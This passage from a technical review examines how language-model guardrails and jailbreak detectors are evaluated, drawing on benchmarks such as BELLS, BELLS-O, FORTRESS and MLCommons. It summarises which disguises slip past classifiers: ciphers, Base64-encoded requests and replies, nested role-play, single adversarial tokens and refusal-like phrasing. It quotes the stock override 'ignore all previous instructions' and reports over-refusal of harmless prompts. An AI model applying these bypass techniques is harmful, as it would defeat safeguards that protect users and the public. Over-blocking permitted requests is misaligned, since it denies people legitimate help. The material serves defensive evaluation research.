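A classifier can also fail on a request it can read. If nearly all its training examples of forbidden requests contain the words "recipe" or "bake", it can score well by looking for those words. It may then miss a request like "How did Grandma make that yellow thing she served at Easter?"

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) explains how training could produce this habit, although it studies refusals by reasoning models, not separate classifiers. It splits a prompt into C, the meaning that makes it harmful or harmless, and S, the superficial features that usually go with refusals, such as formatting or the word "exploit". S is simpler, so the model learns it first. Once S alone gives mostly correct results, training puts little pressure on the model to learn C.

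Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect on 15 guard models. They used 100 very unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, and altered both sets in the same ways. They also rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand in veiled wording, meaning euphemism and metaphor. These are the results for two of the models, in percent:

| Change to the prompt | Llama Guard 3 8B, unsafe missed | Llama Guard 3 8B, safe blocked | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, unsafe missed | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, safe blocked |
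|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Letter missing from keywords | 11 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Vowels missing from keywords | 22 | 2 | 0 | 49 |
| Look-alike symbols in keywords | 10 | 21 | 0 | 92 |
| Letter-shift cipher | 74 | 3 | 21 | 74 |
| Morse code | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Numeric character codes | 71 | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Veiled wording | 32 | – | 6 | – |

Veiled wording is the best test of whether a guardrail relies on particular words, because the prompt is still ordinary English. All 15 models missed more unsafe prompts when the wording was veiled than when it was plain. Some of those misses may be reasonable, since a euphemism can leave doubt about what the user wants.

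The cipher results look more like a failure to decode the text. Granite Guardian caught 79% of the unsafe prompts in the letter-shift cipher but also blocked 74% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Llama Guard 3 blocked more of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones when they were written in numeric codes. It did somewhat better on the letter-shift cipher, catching 26% of the unsafe prompts and blocking 3% of the safe ones.

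Bassani and Sanchez tried a published role-play attack that places the request inside nested fictional scenes. Llama Guard 3 missed between 1% and 15% of the prompts, depending on the scene. When they reworded the template but kept its logic, Llama Guard 3 missed 50% to 65%, and Granite Guardian 3.1's miss rate rose from at most 2% to between 28% and 52%. Both models had apparently learned something about the published wording.

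The most extreme result came from adding a single token, a word or fragment of a word, to each unsafe prompt without rewording it. Bassani and Sanchez found the token with an automatic search, and it made the 15 models miss 44.5% of the prompts on average.

Role-play and encodings work better against different guardrails. Llama Guard 3 missed 10% of unsafe prompts on average across 84 public templates, most of which use role-play or tell the model to disregard its rules. It missed far more under each of the three ciphers. The order was reversed for GPT-4's trained refusals in 2023. The model answered 24 of the 32 harmful prompts under a popular role-play template, 11 in Base64 and five in a letter-shift cipher. A classifier doesn't have to play the character, so role-play creates less conflict for it, but it has more trouble with text it can't decode. Claude v1.3 refused all the role-play,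 which shows that training on one kind of disguise can change which kind works better on a particular model.

### A guard model may answer the prompt

Many classifiers are chat models that a developer has fine-tuned to output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and they can revert to answering prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that two of ten guard models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In the lemon cake example, such a guard would respond to the baker's story by listing ingredients.

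Young suggests that the safety fine-tuning was too weak to override the earlier training as a helpful assistant, but did not test this. The instructions around the prompt may also matter. When Young varied them, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no readable verdict. The CeSIA researchers similarly found that ordinary Llama models failed to answer the question "is this prompt harmful or not?" more than half the time.

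Young regards this role confusion as worse than a missed attack, because the guard produces harmful content of its own. That seems too strong for most systems, because a guard's output normally goes to a program that looks for a verdict, and the user never sees it. The attack gets through if the program treats a reply with no verdict as "safe", and fails if the program blocks the prompt. Young also capped each output at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and counted these failures with an automatic search for long, conversational replies, checking only a sample by hand. Some of the test prompts that count as harmful look innocent, including one that asks what protects against social engineering, so not every helpful reply was dangerous.

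### Why checking the answer helps, and when it doesn't

If a user asks for lemon cake in cipher and the model replies in English, an output classifier can recognise the recipe without decoding anything. It can also recognise a recipe given in reply to a veiled request, because a usable recipe has to list the lemons and the flour even if the request didn't mention them.

Direct evidence on how much it helps to check the model's output is limited. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check both prompts and answers, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which at least one filter, on the input or the output, caught nearly every jailbreak. Neither result shows how much the output check contributed. Wang and colleagues found that a weak output classifier,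 Llama Guard, added little.

An attacker can also disguise the answer. In Wei and colleagues' Base64 test, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 harmful prompts when only the request was in Base64, and 11 when the attack also asked for a reply in Base64. An output classifier that can't decode Base64 would have as much trouble with those replies as an input classifier has with the requests. Role-play can also carry over into the answer, which may partly explain why the tools in Rao and colleagues' tests did worse on answers to disguised prompts.

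Output classifiers rely on surface cues too. Models usually refuse in a few stock phrases, and a classifier can learn to treat any answer containing one as safe. An answer that sounds like a refusal can then pass even if it includes harmful instructions. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that this shortcut is widespread among output classifiers and that smaller versions are generally more vulnerable. Suppressing the internal components behind the shortcut greatly reduced these errors, and the classifiers could still recognise most real refusals.

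### Some disguises ruin the answer

A disguise can also get a request past the classifier but leave the model unable to understand it. In the earlier example of a thousand seeds, the bypass rate was 30% and the attack success rate was 15%. Suppose the tester switches to an obscure cipher. The classifier now lets through 900 of the 1,000 attacks, but the model can understand only 90 of them, which it answers. The bypass rate has tripled to 90%, while the attack success rate has fallen to 9%.

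Wei and colleagues recorded this effect by counting unclear outcomes, in which the model misunderstood the prompt or wandered off the topic, separately from refusals. These are percentages of the 32 prompts:

| Model and encoding | Refused | Answered | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 6 | 3 | 91 |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-4, letter-shift cipher | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 56 | 38 | 6 |
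| Claude v1.3, letter-shift cipher | 6 | 3 | 91 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost immune to requests encoded in Base64 because it couldn't decode them, while GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could. A model's inability to decode a disguised request protects a system only until the operator installs a more capable model. An old classifier in front of the new model would still be unable to decode the request.

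Even an answer on the right topic may be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this with questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics. The researchers trained models to refuse the questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the unrestricted model. Some jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 91%, while at least one had no effect. Two methods got past Claude 3.5's refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped by up to 26%. How often a jailbreak succeeded was not clearly related to how much it lowered accuracy, so an attack success rate doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

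Jailbreaks appear to reduce a model's accuracy less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to the more capable Opus 4.6, using harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. With Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, almost none of the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by much. The study covers only one model family, but it is reason enough not to assume that a disguised request will get a poor answer. Its researchers advise developers to rely on a drop in accuracy only after testing the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task.

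## When does a guardrail catch the disguise but miss the harm?

Disguise usually makes a harmful request harder to catch, but some detectors catch disguised requests more often than plain ones. In tests in early 2025, LLM Guard, an open-source tool from ProtectAI, caught 79.9% of disguised harmful prompts, a bypass rate of about 20%, but only 0.2% of plain ones.

### The BELLS benchmark

Those figures come from BELLS, the benchmark behind *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. The CeSIA researchers assembled 990 plain prompts, with 330 each in the benign, borderline and harmful groups. A typical benign prompt is about what to do after a snake bite, and a borderline one is about where to get a free copy of Photoshop. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, from malware to disinformation, with 30 in each.

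The researchers then made more than 5,000 disguised variants in three families. Syntactic attacks change the text, for example by encoding it in Base64 or reversing it. Narrative attacks put the request into a known template, such as a story within a story. Generative attacks use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until it works. The variants of harmful prompts include 3,557 narrative attacks, 548 syntactic ones and only 60 generative ones, so the researchers reweighted the families to count for about 70%, 19% and 11% of the detection rate, respectively.

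They tested five specialised tools and six general chat models. Each chat model got a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. These are the failure rates, in percent:

| System | Miss rate, plain harmful | Bypass rate, disguised harmful | False positive rate, plain benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.8 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| Prompt Guard | 95.1 | 45.5 | 0.6 |
| LangKit | 76.4 | 45.1 | 6.3 |
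| Lakera Guard | 33.5 | 22.2 | 10.1 |
| NeMo | 13.8 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.4 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Grok 2 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23.6 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| Mistral Large | 13.0 | 35.6 | 10.6 |

(The paper's own summary table seems to have its two detection columns the wrong way round. The figures it heads "adversarial" closely match the averages of its separate results for plain prompts, so the table above switches them.)

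Four of the five specialised tools did worse on plain prompts than on disguised ones. The exception, NVIDIA's NeMo, is effectively a general model in this test because it passes each prompt to GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also missed more plain prompts than disguised ones, but given the margins of error, that difference could be chance. The differences for LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are far too large for chance to explain.

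LLM Guard flagged no plain harmful prompts in nine of the 11 categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. It did well on narrative and generative attacks but caught 0% of requests in simple encodings such as Base64. Its weighted detection rate was 79.9%. If it caught nothing in the whole syntactic family, the highest possible rate was about 81%, so it must have caught nearly all the other attacks.

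Disguise made less difference to the general models. GPT-4 missed about 13% of harmful prompts whether or not they were disguised, though it may have had an advantage because it also gave the prompts their first labels. In a preliminary trial on 100 prompts, a vote among three general models caught 94%, and the best single model caught 90%. However, some of these models also answered requests they had called harmful.

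According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, several of the specialised tools flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

### What a detector learns from a collection of attacks

A detector trained on attacks can learn to recognise wrappers instead of harm, just as a classifier can learn telltale words instead of meaning. Suppose its training examples are known jailbreaks, which all contain a role-play template or an order to ignore the rules, and ordinary questions, which almost never do. A harmful question asked plainly then looks like an ordinary question, and a harmless question about hot chocolate looks like a jailbreak if it is put in a template. A request in an encoding that was missing from the jailbreaks looks like neither, and the detector may let it through.

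Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the Prompt Guard in BELLS, was trained on data of roughly this form. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes benign web text, user prompts and instructions on one side, and prompt injections and jailbreaks on the other.

Newer tests show how closely a detector's verdict can follow the wrapper. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, the successor to BELLS, took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and put both through the same nine kinds of disguise. One kind uses role-play, claimed authority and similar framing. Another puts the request at the end of a list of ordinary questions and answers. This is the percentage of prompts that each system flagged:

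| System | Role-play etc., harmful | Role-play etc., harmless | End of a list, harmful | End of a list, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 91.3 | 94.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| LLM Guard | 51.9 | 63.0 | 52.4 | 64.0 |
| Lakera Guard | 99.2 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0 | 19.0 | 93.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.4 | 7.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 |

PIGuard, a dedicated attack detector, flagged more than nine in ten role-play prompts, whether or not they were harmful. When the same harmful requests came at the end of a harmless list, it flagged about one in 18. Each rate for harmless prompts was measured on 100 prompts and could be off by up to 10 percentage points, but the difference between the role-play and list prompts is far larger.

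General-purpose models can also flag prompts for their encoding rather than their harm. In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.5% of the encoded harmful prompts and 91.9% of the encoded harmless ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 93.9% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of example attacks affects detectors that compare a model's internal signals on a new prompt with its signals on stored examples. When they swapped some of the stored attacks for others, keeping the total the same, detection of some attack families changed substantially. Better coverage of one family could mean worse coverage of another.

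### Were these tools meant to catch plain requests?

A vendor could reply that BELLS tested attack detectors for an ability their makers never claimed. Meta's documentation supports this for Prompt Guard 2. Meta states that the model labels a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". Under that definition, the model should flag a hot chocolate request that includes an order to ignore all previous instructions, but not a plain question about bombs.

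The CeSIA researchers answer that a real misuse filter has to handle many kinds of threat, and that vendors should state the scope of their tools and test within it. With a 95% miss rate, Prompt Guard gives an operator who installs it alone almost no screening of plain requests, though this doesn't show that the tool is badly made.

BELLS-O largely avoids the dispute by testing each specialised tool only on its main job, except for Lakera Guard, whose developer built it for both jobs. On plain prompts, dedicated content classifiers did as well as the general models. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the 300 benign ones, while gpt-oss-120b, the best general model, caught 93.5% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. BELLS's broad conclusion that general models beat specialised tools therefore no longer holds for plain content.

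The dedicated detectors also did well on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models were at a disadvantage because their instructions were to look for harm, not injections. The result still makes sense, because the dedicated detectors look for attempts to override instructions, and in an injection that attempt is itself the offence.

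An attack detector can also be useful as one layer of a system. A commenter on the online post of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argued that flagging jailbreaks is reasonable if the model refuses plain harmful requests and the attackers are unsophisticated. But the 39 models in MLCommons' test answered about 20% of plain requests unsafely, and a detector that ignores plain requests would stop none of those unsafe answers.

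The argument that missed prompts were out of scope is weaker for encodings. A user who sends a harmful request in Base64 is plainly trying to get it past a guardrail, yet both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught 0% of the encoded prompts in BELLS-O. An encoded question contains no order to override anything, so it also falls outside Meta's definition, but an operator might not expect a "jailbreak detector" to miss it.

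### Why a test set needs harmless prompts in disguise

Return to the company that forbids lemon cake recipes but has nothing against hot chocolate. It installs a detector that flags every role-play prompt and nothing else. A tester sends 100 prompts of each kind:

| | Plain | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon cake (forbidden) | 100 of 100 pass: miss rate 100% | 0 of 100 pass: bypass rate 0% |
| Hot chocolate (allowed) | 0 of 100 blocked: false positive rate 0% | 100 of 100 blocked: false positive rate 100% |

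Plain harmless prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the detector blocks none of them. Only the hot chocolate role-plays do.

Harmless controls work best when they use the same disguise as the harmful prompts. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) builds its examples this way. For instance, it puts a harmless goal, protecting one's own work from piracy, in several film-script framings. FORTRESS, another benchmark, also pairs its attacks with benign prompts. In BELLS-O, the five dedicated detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless disguised prompts, and the general models flagged a median of 14.2%. One of the three sets behind these figures wraps a single harmless sentence in hundreds of ways, so it is weak evidence about other requests.

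The same commenter objected that "benign users don't use jailbreaks", so blocking harmless jailbreaks hurts no one. The researchers replied that people write convoluted prompts for fiction and other innocent purposes, and that a good classifier should tell a pancake recipe in a nested story from a bomb recipe in the same story. How much this matters depends on how many users write such prompts. The commenter could be right about a bank where one customer in a hundred writes role-play, because the role-play detector would block only 1% of harmless prompts there, but it would block 30% on a storytelling site where three in ten users write role-play.

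### What the BELLS score leaves out

BELLS ranks systems by a single number:

BELLS score = ¼ × detection rate on disguised harmful prompts + ¼ × detection rate on plain harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate on plain benign prompts)

Giving half the weight to false positives prevents a system that blocks everything from scoring well. But harmless disguised prompts appear nowhere in the formula. Four imaginary detectors show the effect:

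| Detector | BELLS score |
|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 0.50 |
| Flags every disguised prompt and no plain one | 0.75 |
| Flags every disguised prompt and judges plain ones perfectly | 1.00 |

The third detector takes no account of the user's intent, yet its score of 0.75 is higher than the actual scores of LLM Guard (0.700), LangKit (0.665) and Prompt Guard (0.646). The fourth gets a perfect score while blocking every harmless story. If half of the false-positive weight went to harmless disguised prompts, the third detector would fall to 0.50, the same score as a detector that flags nothing, and the fourth would fall to 0.75.

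The researchers left these prompts out because a jailbreak wrapper makes even a benign request ambiguous, and they report sensitivity to wrappers separately. That reason is fair when the wrapper tells the model to abandon its ethics, but a request for a hot chocolate recipe is much less ambiguous when the wrapper is a film script. BELLS-O reverses this choice and counts a benign request in a jailbreak wrapper as benign, so many of the dedicated detectors' apparent catches become false positives. Lakera Guard ranks first on jailbreaks in BELLS-O, catching 95.3% of attacks, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless disguised prompts.

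The plain benign prompts in BELLS are also easy. One asks whether the model likes going to the movies, which few guardrails would block. A commenter on the post suspected that such prompts are too innocent to expose overcautious general models.

Testers check for this kind of caution with over-refusal tests. According to Artificial Analysis, XSTest has 250 safe prompts containing words people associate with unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One of the safe prompts asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls such questions pseudo-malicious prompts and warns that aggressively tuned jailbreak detectors flag them too. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that false positives often came from words like "bomb" in historical or medical discussions. Tehabsim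 and colleagues use OR-Bench, another collection of difficult benign prompts, as a control.

Tests like XSTest use plain prompts with alarming words, so they don't measure how often a guardrail blocks harmless prompts in disguise. A detector that blocks all role-play could allow every safe question in XSTest and still block a novelist's harmless role-play.

### Comparing guardrails at the same false positive rate

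In BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of disguised harmful prompts and GPT-5.4 caught 86.4%. GPT-5.2 also flagged more of the harmless ones, 15.9% compared with 12.5%. GPT-5.2 may be better at recognising attacks, or it may be more likely to flag any prompt.

Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The operator blocks every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts, so a detector's bypass rate depends on the threshold.

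*CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, gives an example. Its fast detector screened 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset:

| Threshold | Bypass rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 16.2% |

Suppose a rival detector has a bypass rate of 7% and a false positive rate of 16.2%. It is worse than the *CT0* detector, which lets through only 4.5% of attacks at that false positive rate, even though 7% is lower than the 11.1% in the first row.

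A fair comparison therefore fixes the false positive rate first. Call the chosen rate α. For each detector, the tester finds the threshold τ that a share α of harmless prompts exceeds, then measures

bypass rate at α = attacks scoring τ or lower ÷ all attacks sent

The harmless set has to be large enough for the chosen false-positive rate. With 210 harmless prompts, a 1% rate means about two are wrongly blocked, so a single unusual prompt could noticeably move the threshold. Guardrails usually need rates that low because nearly all traffic is harmless. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 are wrongly blocked each day.

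Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It summarises all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. On a private test set, Meta measured an AUROC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the larger version of its successor. Despite these similar scores, at a false positive rate of 1% the first missed 78.8% of attacks and the second missed 2.5%.

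Even a fixed false positive rate applies only to the harmless prompts the tester used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on prompts real users had sent to a chatbot. The detector from the manifold-trajectory paper flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on which of four language models it was applied to. Two detectors with a reported 5% rate are therefore comparable only if their developers used the same or similar harmless prompts.

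Tehabsim and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on traffic like that of the real service and reporting detection separately for each attack family. When they recalibrated the detectors on real users' prompts, they brought false positives back under control, but detection was low for some attack families despite a high AUROC. A detector that reacts to disguises can still go unnoticed in tests on real traffic. If 1% of harmless prompts are role-play, a detector could block all of them and stay within a 1% limit on false positives, so the tester also needs the false positive rate on harmless disguised prompts alone.

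## How is an adversarial test set assembled?

Measuring all four rates requires harmful and harmless prompts, each in plain and disguised form, and how the tester makes them affects the result. MLCommons released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of disguised ones. The difference, called the resilience gap, is 7.57 percentage points, compared with about 20 in version 0.5. They warn against reading the smaller gap as progress, because the two versions used different models, seeds, attacks and judges.

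### Fixing the policy

Whether a prompt counts as harmful depends on the policy. For example, a company that forbids lemon cake recipes has to decide whether a list of ingredients without quantities breaks the rule. If it doesn't decide, two testers can score the same guardrail differently.

Policies also vary between companies. *Adversarial Robustness*, a test of 1,000 human-written prompts from the data company Scale AI, gives the example of a companion app that might allow sexual role-play other platforms would forbid. Scale AI, which retired the test in January 2025, graded responses as not harmful, low harm or high harm, and ranked models only on high harm, which covered content nearly any company would object to.

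The categories in *FORTRESS*, a later test set (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), come from law instead. The set covers weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each of its ten subcategories corresponds to US statutes and international agreements. The researchers left out offensive hacking, partly because they couldn't set an objective threshold for when an answer becomes risky. The legal basis justifies the choice of topics, but it doesn't settle whether a particular answer is harmful, and the researchers don't claim that a high-scoring answer breaks any law.

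A category can also be unsuitable for attacks. Maple and colleagues dropped specialized advice, such as medical or financial advice, from version 1.0. MLCommons' standard allows full answers on those topics if the model adds a disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

### Choosing seeds and sending them plain

A tester can write new seeds or borrow them. *WildTeaming at Scale* took the requests for its attack experiments from HarmBench, a 2024 framework for comparing automated attacks. JailbreakBench also offers a fixed, public set of harmful behaviours. Borrowing saves work and makes studies easier to compare, but the collections overlap. According to Knight and colleagues, HarmBench drew on an older collection called AdvBench, and AIR-Bench 2024 drew on HarmBench. Similar results across all three may be partly due to the requests they share.

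The tester then sends every seed to the guardrail in plain form to find the ones it misses even without a disguise. Discarding those seeds is reasonable when testing one guardrail but awkward when testing several, because each may miss different seeds. If five guardrails each block 95 of 100 plain seeds and their misses are unrelated, all five would block only about 77. A tester who keeps every seed and records each guardrail's verdict on the plain form can calculate the bypass rate with or without the missed seeds.

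Maple and colleagues used a more elaborate screen for MLCommons' version 1.0:

1. They sent about 12,000 public practice prompts to 12 models and had an automated judge label the answers.
2. They kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models.
3. Within each of 11 hazards, they ranked those prompts by how many models answered safely, and kept the top 75.
4. Two people chose 24 of each 75, favouring short, direct and clear requests that would be easy to rewrite.

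This left 264 seeds. The two unsafe answers are evidence that a request can lead to harm, and the many safe answers leave room for an attack to make more answers unsafe. However, a prompt could also pass the second step because the judge wrongly labelled two safe answers as unsafe. The screening also makes the seeds unrepresentative of harmful requests in general, so the 11.08% rate of unsafe answers to plain requests applies only to these 264 seeds.

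### Attacks written by experts

For FORTRESS, experienced red teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote each attack by hand in March and April 2025. They had a long list of tactics to try and revised each prompt until it worked on a model. Another expert then reviewed it. Every attack is a single message with its own benign counterpart and rubric, a list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. In the lemon cake example, one question might be whether the answer gives the amount of flour, and another whether it gives the oven temperature.

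Three judge models answer the questions by majority vote, and the share of "yes" answers is the risk score for that response. The average over all attacks is neither a bypass rate nor an attack success rate, because one response can count as 40% harmful. These are some of the results from June 2025:

| Model | Average risk score, out of 100 | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
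| o3 | 17.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard tests 26 models with over 1,010 attacks, 500 of them public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, 13.0, compared with 20.5 for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. A ranking by risk alone therefore puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, even though it refuses about a fifth of benign prompts, more than any other model.

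Experts are good at writing attacks that depend on a believable situation. In FORTRESS, psychological and social engineering worked best across models, and changes of style and language worked least well. But Knight and colleagues note that finding one vulnerability can take hours, so expert-written sets tend to be small. For example, o3's very low score of 3.57 on illegal weapons is based on only nine public FORTRESS prompts.

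The results also depend on who writes the prompts and which models they have practised on. Scale AI tried to limit this effect in its retired set. Ten full-time red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any model, and a colleague who had seen no model's responses selected the prompts. The writers practised on three models that would not be ranked, but they had trained mostly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledges that this could have hurt those models, because the writers knew their weaknesses, or helped them, if developers had already trained the models on similar attacks.

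### Tactics collected from real users

*WildTeaming at Scale* started from two large public logs of chatbot conversations. The researchers took single-message prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, sent them to Tulu2-7B, a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the 16,854 that drew harmful answers. They found 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then had GPT-4 look for those tactics and new ones in the rest. Removing near-duplicates left 5,688 groups of tactics, including using humour to disguise harm and blaming the model in advance for refusing.

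A language model makes each attack by rewriting a plain request using a random selection of tactics. Two filters then discard rewrites that drift off topic or become harmless. WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 prompts with responses, uses two to seven tactics per attack. It comes with a test set of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all disguised.

This method covers many combinations with little human effort, because the 5,688 groups can form about 16 million different pairs and a language model writes the attacks. But the collection leaves out any disguise that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag. Rao and colleagues found that this tool recognised few disguised harmful prompts, so the tactics that hide harm best may be under-represented. Random combinations also differ from the ones people choose. And when one model writes all the attacks, they may share a style that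 a classifier can learn to recognise.

### Every tactic on every seed

In a full grid, like the one MLCommons used for version 0.5, a program applies each tactic to each seed. This tests every tactic on the same requests, and a tester can add a tactic without rewriting the others. The main drawback is size, since ten more tactics on 1,200 seeds add 12,000 prompts to run and score. The results also depend heavily on the list of tactics, and fixed templates work poorly for some requests.

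Most tactics also have settings, such as the length of a fictional scene. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues tried the documented settings of each attack on about 15 practice seeds and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. The benchmark therefore uses strong versions of known attacks, which may work better than those an ordinary user would write.

Some rewrites fail, for example because a translation breaks off halfway. Maple and colleagues replaced these with prompts from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the number of prompts up, but it means that not every seed is rewritten with the same attacks.

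### Automated search

A search program sends an attack to a model, checks the response and revises the attack until the model gives a harmful answer. This method tests one target thoroughly, but it may find the same weakness repeatedly.

*WildTeaming at Scale* compared its own method with three search methods on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. All four found a working attack for 89% to 94% of the requests. The researchers then averaged each method's success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different working attacks within 30 candidates, so a method that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20%.

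Recombined tactics scored 88.1. A search in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt scored 59.5. A search that optimises the prompt mathematically scored 19.4, which means it almost never found a second attack. Another optimisation method, which produces gibberish, needed too much computation to include in this comparison. The researchers designed this measure for their own paper, so it may favour their method. But the two search methods scored here differed widely in variety even though they found a single attack at similar rates, 94.3% and 89.3%.

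Search also makes guardrails difficult to compare. Running the program separately against each guardrail means testing each one on different prompts, while reusing the prompts found against one guardrail puts that guardrail at a disadvantage.

### What happens when only successful attacks are kept

Many builders discard attacks that don't work, which makes a test set harder but can distort comparisons. Suppose someone writes 1,000 attacks and tests them on four guardrails, A to D. Each lets 300 through, so each has a true bypass rate of 30%. B is closely related to A, so 240 of the 300 attacks that pass A also pass B. C and D are unrelated to A, B or each other, so each lets through 30% of the attacks that pass any other guardrail.

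If the builder keeps only the 300 attacks that passed A, A's bypass rate becomes 100% by construction, and B's becomes 80% (240/300). C's and D's stay at 30% (90/300). The published ranking would show large differences between guardrails that are equally good.

Rotating the target reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose the builder writes 900 attacks, tries a different 300 on each of guardrails A, B and C, and keeps the 90 from each group that get through. A lets through all 90 from its own group. If it also lets through 72 from B's group and 27 from C's, its total is 189 of 270, or 70%.

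| Guardrail | All attacks | Only attacks that passed A | Rotation among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| B, similar to A | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 53% |
| D, never a target | 30% | 30% | 30% |

D scores best only because nobody wrote attacks against it. A new product can have the same advantage over older ones that the test set's builder used as targets.

FORTRESS rotated its targets, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a group of other developers each supplying the target for about a fifth of the attempts. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that selecting attacks for their success against a target is generally unfair, and they check for bias using five open-weight models that they hadn't used as targets. These models scored in broadly the same range as the others, which the researchers take as a sign of little bias. The five averaged about 54, compared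 with 42 for all 26 models, so they didn't benefit the way D does in the example. But they may have weaker safeguards, which would hide any advantage from not having been targets. Running attacks that nobody had selected for success would be a better check.

Evidence from another field shows that the effect can be large. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied ordinary language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy questions, then tested all 18 on what was left. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

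The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse when the filter shared its base model. Some of the changes in rank may be noise, because a few questions can reorder the models when nearly all scores lie between 35% and 45%, but a ranking this sensitive is still a poor guide for a buyer.

Maple and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by not testing any model that had helped to make the attacks, but they discovered too late that they had tested one, Qwen2.5-7B. It had helped to write the prompts for one of the 11 attacks and was one of the three models used to choose settings. If R is its rate of unsafe answers under attack, removing that one attack could lower R by at most (1 − R)/10, which is 6 percentage points when R is 40%. This limit doesn't cover the choice of settings, which could have affected all the attacks.

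### Checking that the request survived

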